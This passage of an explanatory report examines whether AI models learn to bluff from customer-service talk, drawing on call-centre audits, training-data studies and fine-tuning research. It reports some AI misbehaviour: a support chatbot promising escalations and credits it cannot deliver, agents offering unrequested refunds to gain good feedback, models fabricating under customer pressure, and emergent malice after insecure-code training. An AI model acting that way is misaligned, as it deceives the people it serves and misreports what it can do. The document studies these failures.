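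Agents did best when one script clearly contained the answer. GAO asked whether a woman with Medigap, a private policy that covers some of the costs Medicare leaves to patients, could also get a Medicare drug discount card, and agents answered correctly in 81 percent of these calls. When asked which card was cheapest, they were right 76 percent of the time. Many of them had recently had special training on that question, with a script and an online tool.

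To answer the question about the $600 credit, an agent needed two scripts. The first gave the general rules and referred her to the second, which listed the income that didn't count. Most agents appear to have stopped at the first. The scripts therefore seem to have helped agents answer the Medigap question correctly but led them to the wrong answer about the credit. But these were different questions, and GAO didn't test the same question with and without a script. The Medigap question also had a yes-or-no answer, so even an agent who guessed had a fair chance of being right.

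Some agents didn't seem to open a script, while others chose the wrong one, stopped reading too soon or misunderstood the words. One agent read that Medicare pays for a power wheelchair only if the patient has adequate "trunk strength", meaning upper-body strength. She told the caller that the patient needed enough space for the wheelchair in the trunk of his car.

Another agent said Medicare would cover an eye examination except for "refraction", and added, "but I don't know exactly what that is." A routine eye examination is largely a refraction, so the caller got the false impression that Medicare would pay. The agent admitted that she didn't know the word, but didn't realise that her whole answer depended on it.

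The agency and its contractor did not routinely test scripts on agents or callers before using them, and GAO recommended that they start. GAO still considered scripts a reasonable way for staff with little background knowledge to give accurate and consistent answers. A script that contains the right answer in plain words gives an agent good grounds for what she says and less reason to bluff. The call-centre explanation tends to treat scripts as part of the problem because they also let employers control what staff may say.

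### The Canadian tax agency's chatbot

The Canadian auditors also tested the tax agency's chatbot, Charlie, which answers common questions about taxes and benefits on the agency's website. They asked Charlie and other AI tools publicly available online the same six questions, two each on individual taxes, business taxes and benefits. Charlie answered two of the six accurately, and the other tools answered five.

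Six questions are too few to rank the systems with any confidence, since two more correct answers would have raised Charlie's score from two out of six to four. The auditors gave the other tools a single combined score and did not name them, and AI tools have improved a great deal since 2025. Charlie's score is also not comparable to the human agents' 17 percent on individual taxes, because theirs came from many more questions on a single subject.

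The auditors described Charlie's replies as brief, with little context, but did not report what was wrong with the four that failed. Charlie may have stated false tax rules, left out something essential, or said it couldn't help.

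## How service talk reaches a model's training data

The wrong answers that GAO's callers heard could affect an AI assistant only if similar talk, or the habits behind it, entered the assistant's training. It could enter through public web pages, published dialogue collections, companies' own transcripts, service conversations written by other models, or the people who rate a model's replies.

### Help pages and reviews on the web

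Developers collect most of their pretraining text by crawling the web, and large open collections of it often come with no summary of their contents. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of cleaned web text into 24 page formats, including "Customer Support". It also measures how the mix of formats changes under two filters that select pages for training, one favouring educational pages and the other favouring text that resembles a reference set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations.

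| Page format | All cleaned text | After the educational filter | After the GPT-4 filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Frequently asked questions | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Question-and-answer forum | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| User review | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Customer-support pages made up about 1.6 billion tokens of the collection. The label covers help that an organisation writes for the public, such as troubleshooting guides, rather than conversations. The writer of a guide chooses which questions to answer and can check the answers before publishing. A model could learn a company's policies and tone from such pages, but they rarely show what an agent does when she doesn't know the answer.

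Conversations between staff and customers are harder to count because the classifier gave each page a single label. A company's reply to a complaint would usually count as part of a user review. An official support forum would probably count as a question-and-answer forum or a comment section, as would sites such as Quora and Reddit, where most answers come from other users. The four formats in the table make up 3.9 percent of the unfiltered text. Staff replies to customers are probably a much smaller share, although some may be in comment sections, which account for another 8.3 percent.

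The GPT-4 filter cut the share of customer-support pages by more than half and roughly tripled the share of question-and-answer forums. If assistants had learned to talk like service agents, one might expect the filter to favour service pages, so this is evidence against the call-centre explanation. The evidence is weak because guides don't read like conversations, whoever writes them.

All these shares are approximate because they come from a classifier that Wettig and colleagues trained to copy a large language model's judgements. On pages where the large model was confident, the classifier chose the same format 92 percent of the time overall, but only about 80 percent of the time for the format it handled worst. Errors of that size matter for a category that makes up less than one percent of the text.

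### Published collections of dialogue

Researchers have also published service conversations for training and testing chatbots. Customer Support on Twitter contains about three million tweets between customers and large companies. MultiWOZ has about 10,000 conversations in which crowd workers played tourists and the clerks who helped them find hotels, restaurants and trains. The Action-Based Conversations Dataset is about the same size, and the people playing its agents had to follow a retailer's written policies. DialogStudio, a collection that Salesforce researchers released in 2023 for training dialogue models, includes both sets of acted conversations.

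Acted conversations are an unlikely source of a call-centre habit. MultiWOZ's clerks could look up answers in a database, and no employer was measuring their handle time. The tweets came from real companies, so they are more likely to reflect workplace rules.

*Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?* (Cooray, Sumanathilaka and Raju, 2026) mentions earlier work that trained chatbots on customer-support tweets and installed them on two social robots, Temi and Pepper. It also describes Chinese and Korean telecoms collections, one with 90,000 training examples. The paper calls public English data for longer service conversations scarce, largely for privacy reasons, though MultiWOZ and the Action-Based Conversations Dataset are both in English.

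Ten thousand conversations would be a negligible part of a web-sized collection. They could matter more in imitation training, which uses far fewer examples. It is unknown which commercial assistants have trained on any of these datasets.

### Companies' own transcripts

Companies have far more service talk than they publish, and some train models on it. The clearest example is the tool that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied. It suggested replies to agents who gave technical support by chat for a company selling software to small American businesses. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines.

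The tool's developer started with GPT-3, a general language model from OpenAI, and trained it on the company's past chats. The chats were labelled by whether they resolved the customer's problem and how long they took, and those by top performers were given extra weight. The training therefore favoured solving problems quickly, in the way the company's best agents did. Further training favoured replies that showed empathy, pointed to suitable technical documents and avoided unprofessional language.

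None of the labels that Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention directly recorded whether the agent's statements were true. Many false statements would show up in the resolution label, because a wrong instruction usually leaves the software broken. A wrong answer about a tax rule would be less likely to show up, because the customer might not discover the error for months. Payroll, taxes and account access together made up half of the chats.

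The tool learned from transcripts and their results that phrases such as "I can definitely assist you with this!" went with good outcomes. Coaches at Thistle, the Glasgow insurance company, listened for almost the same promise, which was on their scoring sheet, but nobody had to write a rule for the tool. This is good evidence that a model can acquire the confident manner of service work from service data. It isn't evidence of bluffing, since an agent can promise to help and then look up the answer.

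The tool could also avoid guessing. When it had too little training data on a topic, it made no suggestion and left the agent to reply alone. This did the company little harm, because a person was already handling the chat. An assistant that talks to customers directly can't stay silent in the same way.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues analysed three million chats by 5,172 agents. The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare how agents' results changed after they got it with how results changed over the same period for agents without it.

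| Measure | Average before the tool | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Problems resolved per hour | 1.97 | Up 0.30, or 15% |
| Average handle time | 43 minutes | Down 3.7 minutes |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | Up 0.37 |
| Resolution rate | 82% | Up 1.3 percentage points, not statistically significant |
| Satisfaction score | 80 | Almost none |
| Chats in which the customer asked for a manager | About 6% | Down by almost a quarter |

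Managers decided which agents got the tool first, which could have biased the results. In an earlier pilot, the tool was assigned at random among about 50 agents, and productivity rose by a similar amount. But the researchers had no data on the pilot's control group, so they compared the agents who got the tool with all those who didn't have it.

The fall in requests for a manager matters most for the call-centre explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat these requests as a sign of how much customers trust an agent's competence, and they had no data on how often agents transferred chats. Customers became much less likely to ask for a manager, but the share of problems that agents solved hardly changed, so the tool may have reduced requests by making agents sound more competent. But agents also worked faster and wrote clearer English, and either improvement could have given customers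 good reason to trust them more.

The least skilled agents gained most from the tool, resolving 36 percent more problems per hour, and their messages became more like those of the most skilled. The most skilled agents got slightly worse at resolving problems and satisfying customers, possibly because they accepted adequate suggestions instead of working out better replies themselves. The tool kept training on their chats, so its suggestions could influence the examples that later versions learned from.

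Ni and colleagues report a later experiment in which Alibaba randomly gave some of its chat agents an AI assistant that diagnosed problems and proposed solutions. Those agents finished chats faster, as in the earlier study, but unlike in that study, customers also gave them higher ratings.

Whether companies have supplied similar transcripts to the developers of general assistants is unknown, and customers' personal details give them a reason not to.

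### Service conversations written by models

Developers can avoid the privacy problem by having models write the conversations. Cooray and colleagues started with a public collection of 301,822 synthetic banking conversations containing about 5.5 million messages. They kept about 200,000 conversations, leaving out very short and very long ones. They then had a language model summarise the earlier part of each conversation and refine the agent's replies, and trained nine small models on the results.

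The confident promise also appears in model-written dialogue. In one conversation, which the researchers excluded because it was too short, a customer asks about an international transfer. The agent replies, "I can certainly help with that," and asks for a name and account number. A model that writes such dialogue draws on what it has learned about how agents talk, so this way of talking could spread from one model to another without new human transcripts.

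Synthetic conversations could also encourage fabrication because there is no real bank account behind them, so the writer has to make up any balance the agent states. Within the story, the agent has looked up the balance and isn't bluffing, but the conversation may contain only a question followed by a precise figure. Whether a model trained on it learns to invent balances would depend partly on whether the examples show the agent looking up the information.

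This collection shows that a developer can obtain service dialogue in bulk, but not that the makers of general assistants have done so. The amount of service dialogue in their training data is unknown.

### Call-centre companies that also supply AI raters

Some companies, such as the American outsourcing firm TaskUs, provide both call-centre staff and workers for AI training. According to an edgar.tools summary of its March 2025 filing, TaskUs offers customer service alongside AI services such as data annotation and support for language models. It reported 65,500 staff at the end of 2025. AI services brought in more than $200 million of its $1.184 billion revenue that year, or about a sixth, according to Quartr's *Taskus (TASK) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026).

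TELUS Digital (2026) announced that it was expanding its customer-service and AI data operations together in Asia-Pacific and Argentina. The *2023 Annual Report* of the company, then called TELUS International, traces its data-annotation and search-relevance business to Lionbridge. This suggests that TELUS entered the field by buying a specialist business, not by turning call-centre agents into raters.

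The overlap between these industries is therefore well documented, in that some companies work in both. For a call-centre norm to reach a model this way, the same people would have to do both jobs, or managers would have to apply similar rules to both. The company documents don't establish either, and evidence about one large group of raters suggests the first is unlikely.

*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reposts an investigation by the journalist Varsha Bansal into the people who rate Google's AI products. Many of them worked for GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by Hitachi. Workers said most early hires were teachers, and others included writers and people with doctorates in physics. Bansal interviewed only ten current and former workers, so their account may be incomplete, but none of the groups they named came from call centres.

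Their working conditions were more like those of a call centre. One rater said her time limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, check and rate about 500 words. Another, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, was told at first to put quality before speed. Managers soon asked why she was taking so long, and two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". Agents at Thistle described much the same gap between what managers said about quality and what they rewarded. Time pressure is common in outsourced work, though, so the resemblance doesn't show that GlobalLogic borrowed its methods from call centres.

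### Instructions not to skip unfamiliar topics

In December 2024, TechCrunch reported on a change to the rules for contractors rating Gemini, Google's AI assistant. The old rules, as summarised in Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, told raters to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. The new rules read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to judge the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful material that required a signed consent form to review.

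Skipping had worked as a kind of escalation. One contractor objected that skipping was meant to improve accuracy by passing the task to someone better qualified. The new rules removed that option but still let raters admit ignorance in the note, so they didn't require anyone to bluff. The note's usefulness would depend on what Google did with it. If Google counted the rating in full despite the note, a rater who didn't understand a reply's medical content could still raise its score for being clear and well organised.

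Some raters said they had to do more than the new wording required. One told Bansal that he received several questions a day that he wasn't qualified to handle. He had recently had to check the accuracy of two, on astrophysics and mathematics, despite having "no knowledge" of the subjects. Jackson-Artis, who also entered information into the model, had to add details about chemotherapy for bladder cancer.

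Google's earlier instructions also set a low standard for checking. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* draws on a Bloomberg report about guidelines for Bard, Gemini's predecessor. For some tasks, workers were asked to rely on what they already knew or a quick web search, with the instruction "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One training example concerned doses of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug.

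Accuracy also counted under these rules. A GlobalLogic worker told Bansal that she rated replies on whether they were factual and cited accurate sources. Google told Engadget that raters also assess style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help the company measure how well its systems work. If so, the ratings might affect which changes Google keeps, without training Gemini directly. Other developers may use ratings differently, and the Gemini rules don't show how common such instructions are elsewhere.

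### Presence in the data and influence on behaviour

Developers of general assistants mostly don't disclose what they train on, so outsiders can't tell how much of it is service talk. The 0.8 percent figure describes help pages in one open collection. It may differ greatly from the share in a given commercial assistant's training data, especially after the developer has filtered the web text and added its own dialogue.

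Even knowing exactly what share of the training data was service talk wouldn't show how much it affected a model's behaviour. The developer of the support tool gave some chats more weight than others, so two chats of the same length could have different effects. A few thousand conversations used in imitation training might also shape an assistant's manner more than billions of tokens of help pages in pretraining. And service talk could make up a large part of the data but teach a model little that it wouldn't have learned from other confident writing.

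An experiment on AI agents with stored memories shows that a little service experience can have a large effect if it comes with feedback. For *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave a model a record of past actions and their feedback, then a new request. In more than 60 percent of cases, leading models of the time chose what had worked before at the expense of the user or the business. In one example, a service agent offers refunds nobody has asked for because past refunds had received good feedback. The models read these records while answering and had not trained on them, so the result doesn't show how training on service transcripts affects a model.

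## What a model learns by imitating service agents

Suppose a developer trains a model to imitate the agents in a shop's chat transcripts. In one transcript, the shopper with the opened headphones asks whether she can get a refund. The agent writes, "Let me check that for you," and a minute later, "You can have store credit until the 14th."

The developer splits the transcript into an input, which is the shopper's question, and a target, which is the agent's reply. The model works through the target one word at a time. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the question and the reply so far. The *loss* measures how poorly it predicted the words the agent actually wrote:

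loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave the agent's first word, p₂ the probability it gave her second, and so on. If the model gave "store" a probability of 0.2, that word would add 1.6 to the loss, but at 0.8 it would add only 0.2. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss, which makes "store credit until the 14th" more likely after similar questions.

The loss doesn't depend on whether the reply is true or how the agent found the answer. In the minute between her two messages, she opened the shopper's order, saw the date of purchase and read the policy on sale goods. If she had got stuck, she could have asked her supervisor or offered to call back. The transcript contains only her words, so the loss would be the same if she had made the date up.

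### When the agent can see more than the model

Imitation can go wrong when the person has information that the model lacks, as Gao argued in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021). Behaviour cloning is another name for imitation training. A model that can't see the date of purchase can at best match how often agents gave each reply to that question, which depends on how common each date was:

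P(reply) = the sum, over all possible dates, of P(reply given the date) × P(date)

Gao points out that drawing a reply from this formula is equivalent to guessing the date and then answering as confidently as someone who had seen it.

Suppose 70 percent of the shoppers who ask about opened sale goods are still within the fourteen days and 30 percent are too late. The agents check every order and answer correctly. The model is given only the question, so its average loss is lowest when it assigns 70 percent probability to "yes" and 30 percent to "no". If it answers at those rates, it will be right 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A developer could make it always give the likelier reply, which would be right 70 percent of the time, but then it would promise store credit to every shopper who was too late. The model would hardly ever say "I can't see your order", because the agents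 it imitates could always see the order.

The model in this example learned to state guesses as facts even though the agents never bluffed and nobody penalised them for admitting ignorance. Service transcripts could therefore teach a model to bluff even if the first two links of the call-centre explanation were false, and bluffing learned this way would not be evidence that service workers bluff.

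A developer can reduce the problem by adding the order record to the input, or by giving the model a lookup tool and including the agent's searches in the training examples. Gao doubted that anyone could supply all the relevant information, because people leave so much unsaid, and warned that the model gives no sign when some is missing.

Conversely, a model that knows more than the person it imitates may learn to ask for information it doesn't need. Today's best models probably know more general facts than most service agents, so transcripts could make them too cautious about general questions, such as how headphones work, while still making them too confident about a particular shopper's order.

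### Promises that only the agent can keep

A human agent who says "Let me check that for you" can go and check, but a model that copies the phrase without having a lookup tool can't. In *The Chatbot That Inherited Your Support Team's Worst Habits* (2026), the software engineer Tian Pan describes a support chatbot trained on a year of real transcripts. It tells customers that it has passed their problem to a second-line queue, but it isn't connected to one, so they wait for a reply that nobody will send. It offers credits it has no authority to grant. It also says "let me see what I can do", a phrase that gave human agents time to consult a supervisor.

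Pan thinks companies miss these habits because they test a chatbot by asking whether a reasonable agent might give the same reply. A false escalation passes that test, since a real agent would often have escalated. He recommends removing or rewriting such sentences before training, then testing whether the chatbot can carry out every action it promises.

The mechanism is plausible because it follows from how the loss works, but Pan offers no measurements. He doesn't identify the company, count how often its chatbot made empty promises, or compare it with a chatbot trained on other text. He also blames this kind of training for the Air Canada chatbot's invented fare policy without showing how that chatbot was trained.

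Pan overstates the case when he says truth played no part in the training. If most of the agents' answers were true, imitating them would make the model more likely to give many true answers. Pan himself calls transcripts the best way to teach a model a company's products and policies.

His examples also fit the call-centre explanation less well than they seem to. An agent who says she has escalated a problem, and has done so, is being honest. The chatbot has copied her sentence but has no way to escalate the problem. Promises it can't keep can also lead to more fabrication. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) tested a simulated bank agent and found the most fabrication when the customer pressed for commitments, because the agent then had to explain why it couldn't keep them.

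### How often a faithful imitator would bluff

The mismatch could affect a whole set of questions. In a second hypothetical example, human agents state an answer in 95 percent of their turns. The model copies that rate exactly but can answer only 60 percent of the questions correctly. Whether it can answer a question correctly is unrelated to whether the humans answered it.

| | Model states an answer | Model doesn't |
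|---|---|---|
| Model knows (60%) | 57% | 3% |
| Model doesn't know (40%) | 38% | 2% |

The model presents a guess as an answer on 38 percent of all questions (0.95 × 0.40). These are all bluffs, even if some of the guesses are right.

In this example, the norm against admitting ignorance affects only one figure, the 95 percent of turns in which agents state an answer. If the call centre dropped the norm and its agents then stated an answer in 80 percent of turns, the model's share of bluffs would fall from 38 to 32 percent. A lookup tool that raised the share of questions the model could answer correctly from 60 to 90 percent would cut bluffs to 9.5 percent. On these figures, the share of questions the model can't answer matters more than how willing the staff were to say "I don't know".

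The assumption that the model's knowledge is unrelated to the agents' answers makes little difference when the model answers 95 percent of questions. It knows the answers to only 60 percent, so even if it said "I don't know" only when it didn't know, it would still bluff on 35 percent of all questions, compared with 38 percent under the assumption. If it answered 80 percent of questions, it would bluff on 20 percent at best, compared with 32 percent under the assumption.

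### Experiments with facts the model doesn't know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this assumption in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. To measure how unfamiliar each trivia question was to Llama 2 7B, a small open model, they sampled twelve answers from it and counted the wrong ones. They then trained three copies of the model, each on different replies.

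- The first copy trained on the true answer to every question. As test questions became less familiar, it gave more and more wrong answers.
- The second trained on "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions and true answers for the rest. It increasingly said "I don't know" as test questions became less familiar.
- The third trained on just as many "I don't know" replies, but they had nothing to do with what the model knew. Its own "I don't know" replies didn't track its knowledge either.

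Service transcripts are probably most like the third copy's data, because an agent says "I don't know" when she lacks the answer, whether or not the model could answer. Adding transcripts from more honest agents might therefore make a model say "I don't know" more often without making it do so on the questions it can't answer.

Kang and colleagues also found that a model learns what kind of guess to make. In a multiple-choice test, they arranged the training data so that the right answer to unfamiliar questions was always B or C. The trained model then tended to choose B or C on unfamiliar test questions. A model trained on service chats might likewise learn to answer questions about a delivery with a date, even when it has to guess.

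Training a model on new facts can also make it less accurate about facts it already knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, each of a large set of factual questions 170 times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the training data, always using true answers.

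A model trained only on facts it didn't know got 37.5 percent of test questions right when training stopped at the best point, but 25.8 percent after 50 passes through the data, when it had memorised the new facts. Between those two points, its accuracy on facts it had known reliably before training fell from 95.6 to 55.8 percent. Most of the harm came late in training, so a developer who stops early can avoid much of it.

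In an experiment where half the facts were unknown, Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to the unknown facts with "I don't know". The table, calculated from their results, shows how the model responded to all the test questions when training stopped at the best point.

| Training reply for unknown facts | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43% | 57% | 0% |
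| "I don't know" | 36% | 22% | 41% |

The change reduced the model's correct answers by about seven per hundred questions and its wrong answers by about 35. A manager who counted only correct answers would prefer the first model.

### Learning to bluff or forgetting the facts

Gekhman and colleagues thought that training a model on facts it doesn't know probably teaches it to answer without grounds. That would support the call-centre explanation, since the model would be acquiring a general habit of bluffing. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) later tested this idea against others in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They first reproduced the damage in newer open models. In one of them, accuracy on known facts left out of training peaked at 93 percent, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed high when the training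 data contained only known facts.

They then trained models on invented facts about invented things, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena" for a city, and others with random codes. Facts about things with realistic names made the models forget real facts, and the forgetting increased steeply with the number of invented facts. Even a million facts about things with random codes caused almost no forgetting. If the models were learning a habit of answering without grounds, both kinds of fact should have caused similar forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with similar ones the model has already stored.

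This weakens the best-known evidence that imitation teaches models to bluff, because forgetting is a different failure from bluffing. But Kaplan and colleagues counted only errors on questions the model could answer before training. A model can't forget a shopper's refund date, because it never stored it. For questions about such dates, the relevant behaviour is how the model responds when it never had the answer.

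Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested that more directly in *Stick to What You Know*. They took 3,468 example conversations from a public, crowd-sourced collection and broke the replies into separate claims. They wrote five questions about each claim and had a small open model, Qwen 3 4B, answer each question twice. They counted a claim as known if the model gave a supporting answer to at least two of the questions and a contradicting answer to no more than two. About 79 percent of the factual claims passed. They rewrote the replies without the claims that failed, or replaced a reply with a refusal if too little remained, and trained the model on the result.

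They then asked the trained model for short biographies of 500 people. They compared it with two others, one trained on the original replies and one trained on replies after an earlier method had removed claims with low probability under the model.

| Training replies | People it declined to describe | Claims that evidence supported | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 36% | 5,061 |
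| Improbable claims removed | 3 | 45% | 5,043 |
| Unknown claims removed, some refusals added | 252 | 56% | 2,561 |

The middle row is the most informative for the missing-context problem. That model declined no more often than the first and made about as many true claims, but fewer false ones. Cutting claims that went beyond the model's knowledge from the training examples therefore seems to reduce fabrication even when the model doesn't learn to say "I don't know". The model in the last row was also trained on refusals, so its results combine two effects. It was much more cautious and made only half as many true claims.

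Contributors to an open project, not call-centre agents, wrote the original replies. Anyone who knows more than the model can write a true reply that trains it to guess. These experiments support the claim that imitation can cause fabrication, but they give no reason to think that imitating service agents causes more of it than imitating other well-informed people.

### Copying a confident manner

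Imitation training can also pass on a way of speaking without the knowledge behind it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models on replies from ChatGPT, a much more capable model. GPT-4 judged that 57 percent of the open models' replies sounded authoritative before this training and 98 or 99 percent did afterwards, about the same as for ChatGPT's own replies.

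Accuracy went the other way on a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google.

| Training data | Smaller model (7B) | Larger model (13B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| ChatGPT's replies on a broad mix of subjects | 10% | 15% |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22% | 27% |

ChatGPT itself scored 31 percent. Crowd workers judged about 70 percent of the imitators' replies equal to or better than ChatGPT's, apparently because many workers didn't notice the errors. One imitator explained a machine-learning method in a tidy list like ChatGPT's, but every point was wrong.

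This is good evidence that a model can acquire a confident tone while becoming less accurate. But imitating answers to similar questions improved accuracy, as the last row of the table shows. So a model trained on a shop's own refund chats might become both more confident and more often right about refunds, and make its worst errors on subjects the chats don't cover.

The imitators also copied ChatGPT's caution. They produced less toxic text as they trained on more of its replies, partly because they declined requests the way it did. If agents in transcripts often say that they need to check, a model trained on those transcripts can copy that too. The models in the experiment are old and small by today's standards, and ChatGPT isn't a service agent, so the experiment is evidence only that models can imitate style in general.

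### What sort of character would give this reply?

A model could also pick up habits that its training examples never show, according to the persona selection model, a theory from Marks and colleagues. In this theory, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, one asks what sort of character would answer the request that way.

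Their main evidence comes from training that had surprising side effects. A model trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests began to express a wish to harm people. A person who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in other ways, so the training made a malicious character more likely. The same training did not have this broad effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, because the model was then just following instructions.

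The theory suggests that in service chats, the context of a confident answer matters as much as the answer. An agent who visibly searches before saying "store credit until the 14th" seems careful, but one who says it immediately might be an expert or a bluffer, and a model that doesn't know the policy can't easily tell which.

A long run of answers would reveal more. If a careful agent states an answer in 95 percent of turns, she has only about a 0.6 percent chance of doing so 100 times in a row. Transcripts with no admissions of ignorance would therefore suggest an agent who never makes them. A few honest admissions would be evidence against this, so a developer who deletes chats in which the agent couldn't help might make the character worse.

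But a model could fabricate even while portraying an honest agent. Marks and colleagues compare a model to an author who mistakenly believes that water boils at 50°C and so has a character say it. An author who doesn't know the refund policy can't write accurate lines for a character who does. Similarly, a model simulating a conscientious expert might invent the policy because the expert always has an answer.

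Models sometimes write as if they had human bodies and possessions. Marks and colleagues mention that OpenAI's o3 wrote that it had run code on its own laptop, and that a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver goods "in person". "Let me check that for you" could also come from imitating people, who usually can check when they write it. These examples show that models imitate how people describe their own circumstances, but not that they learned to do so from service workers.

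### Which human roles the assistant resembles

If assistants had inherited their character from call centres, we might expect a model's internal activity when it answers as itself to resemble its activity when it plays a service agent. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer the same questions in each of 275 roles, from *editor* to *ghost*. They averaged each model's internal activity for each role, then compared the result with its activity when it answered as itself.

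*Generalist* was among the five closest roles in all three models. *Interpreter* and *synthesizer* were each among the closest in two, and the lists also included *teacher*, *reviewer* and *moderator*. None of the lists included a customer-service role. Some of the closest personality traits, such as *patient*, *diplomatic* and *supportive*, would suit a call centre's style rules, but others, such as *methodical*, *meticulous* and *conscientious*, don't describe a bluffer.

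The helpful character seems to exist before developers train the assistant. Lu and colleagues pushed two base models' internal activity towards the assistant and had them complete the phrase "My job is to". The models then described more supportive and professional roles, such as therapists and consultants, which fits a broad mixture of helpful professionals better than call-centre workers.

Models pushed away from their default assistant character sometimes made more things up. One model, told to act as an economist, normally said that a company had developed it, but after a push it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. In this case, the default assistant was the more truthful character.

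All this is weak evidence against the call-centre explanation. Another AI model helped write the list of roles, and a service agent can't appear among the closest roles unless the list includes one. Lu and colleagues also didn't measure whether models are honest about what they don't know, and a model can resemble a reviewer without being honest in this way.

### Warmth and wrong answers

No published experiment appears to vary a model's service tone or role and measure how often it fabricates. The closest one varied warmth, which many call centres require. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations between people and AI models. They rewrote the AI replies to sound warmer without changing their content, then trained five models on the results.

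The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. Their scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, though the smallest model did worse on general knowledge. To check that training itself wasn't responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on direct, concise and unemotional versions of the same replies. These cold models did about as well as the originals or better.

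The study by Ibrahim and colleagues is the best available evidence that a style rule that never mentions facts can make a model less accurate. It supports only part of the call-centre explanation, because a service agent should sound sure as well as warm, and the cold replies, which were direct, did no comparable harm to accuracy. The study also counted wrong answers but not how often the models said "I don't know", so it can't show whether warmth made them bluff.

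Some of the extra errors came from agreeing with the user. When the question included a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and the gap was slightly wider when the user also expressed emotion. An upset shopper who wrongly writes that she is sure she has thirty days to return her headphones would meet both conditions. Instructing two of the models to be warm, instead of training them to be, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

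## What satisfaction scores and preference ratings reward

Imitation training teaches a model a range of replies, and training on preference ratings then makes the kinds that raters prefer more likely. Call centres similarly use customers' ratings to judge their agents. Both kinds of rating could encourage bluffing if raters don't notice that an answer is wrong and score it higher than an honest "I don't know".

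### Satisfied callers and wrong answers

Around the time its agents did so badly on the auditors' test calls, the Canada Revenue Agency reported that 77 percent of callers were satisfied. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that this figure came from surveys of less than 2 percent of answered calls. The surveys also excluded everyone who never reached an agent, and in 2024–25 agents answered only about a third of the calls the agency received. Complaints about agents' service had risen by 145 percent in three years.

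The gap between satisfaction and accuracy is probably smaller than these figures suggest, since real callers seem to have got accurate answers more often than the auditors did. Many of the satisfied callers may have been given correct answers. Finding out whether callers are happy with wrong answers would require comparing satisfaction and accuracy on the same calls.

Jardine (1995), in *Maybe the 55 Percent Rule Doesn't Tell the Whole Story*, asked library users about both their satisfaction and the answer they got. A student surveyed people who had just asked a question at the University at Albany's reference desk. Of the 100 who completed the survey, 99 said they would go back to the same librarian. Six did not say that they had received a satisfactory answer, yet five of those six gave the librarian the highest satisfaction rating. More than a quarter of those who said they had received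 a satisfactory answer gave a lower rating.

This suggests that manner can matter as much as the answer, but not that library users punish honesty. Three of the very satisfied people said they hadn't got a satisfactory answer, but explained that the information was unavailable and the librarian wasn't to blame. A patient, friendly librarian may be able to leave a question unanswered without losing the user's goodwill.

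The survey was small, the librarians knew about it, and nobody checked whether the "satisfactory" answers were true. Jardine also mentions a larger study in which library-science students posed as users, and only 60 to 64 percent of them said they would return to the same librarian. The two studies differed too much to compare closely, but people who know how a librarian should handle a question may well be harder to please.

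### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

People may react differently to an adviser who seems unsure of herself than to one who explains how uncertain the facts are. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 experiments in which 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event and made a forecast. Some participants then rated the advice, while others chose between two advisers.

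Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure" than of confident ones. But they did not mind advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who called one event "more likely" than another. When they had to choose between an adviser who gave certain advice and one who gave uncertain advice, they more often picked the second. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* mentions one exception, which is that participants disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident added "probably".

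In later experiments, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) measured whether people followed the advice. In all but one, participants were at least slightly more likely to choose the adviser's forecast over their own if it came with a confidence interval, a range likely to contain the true figure.

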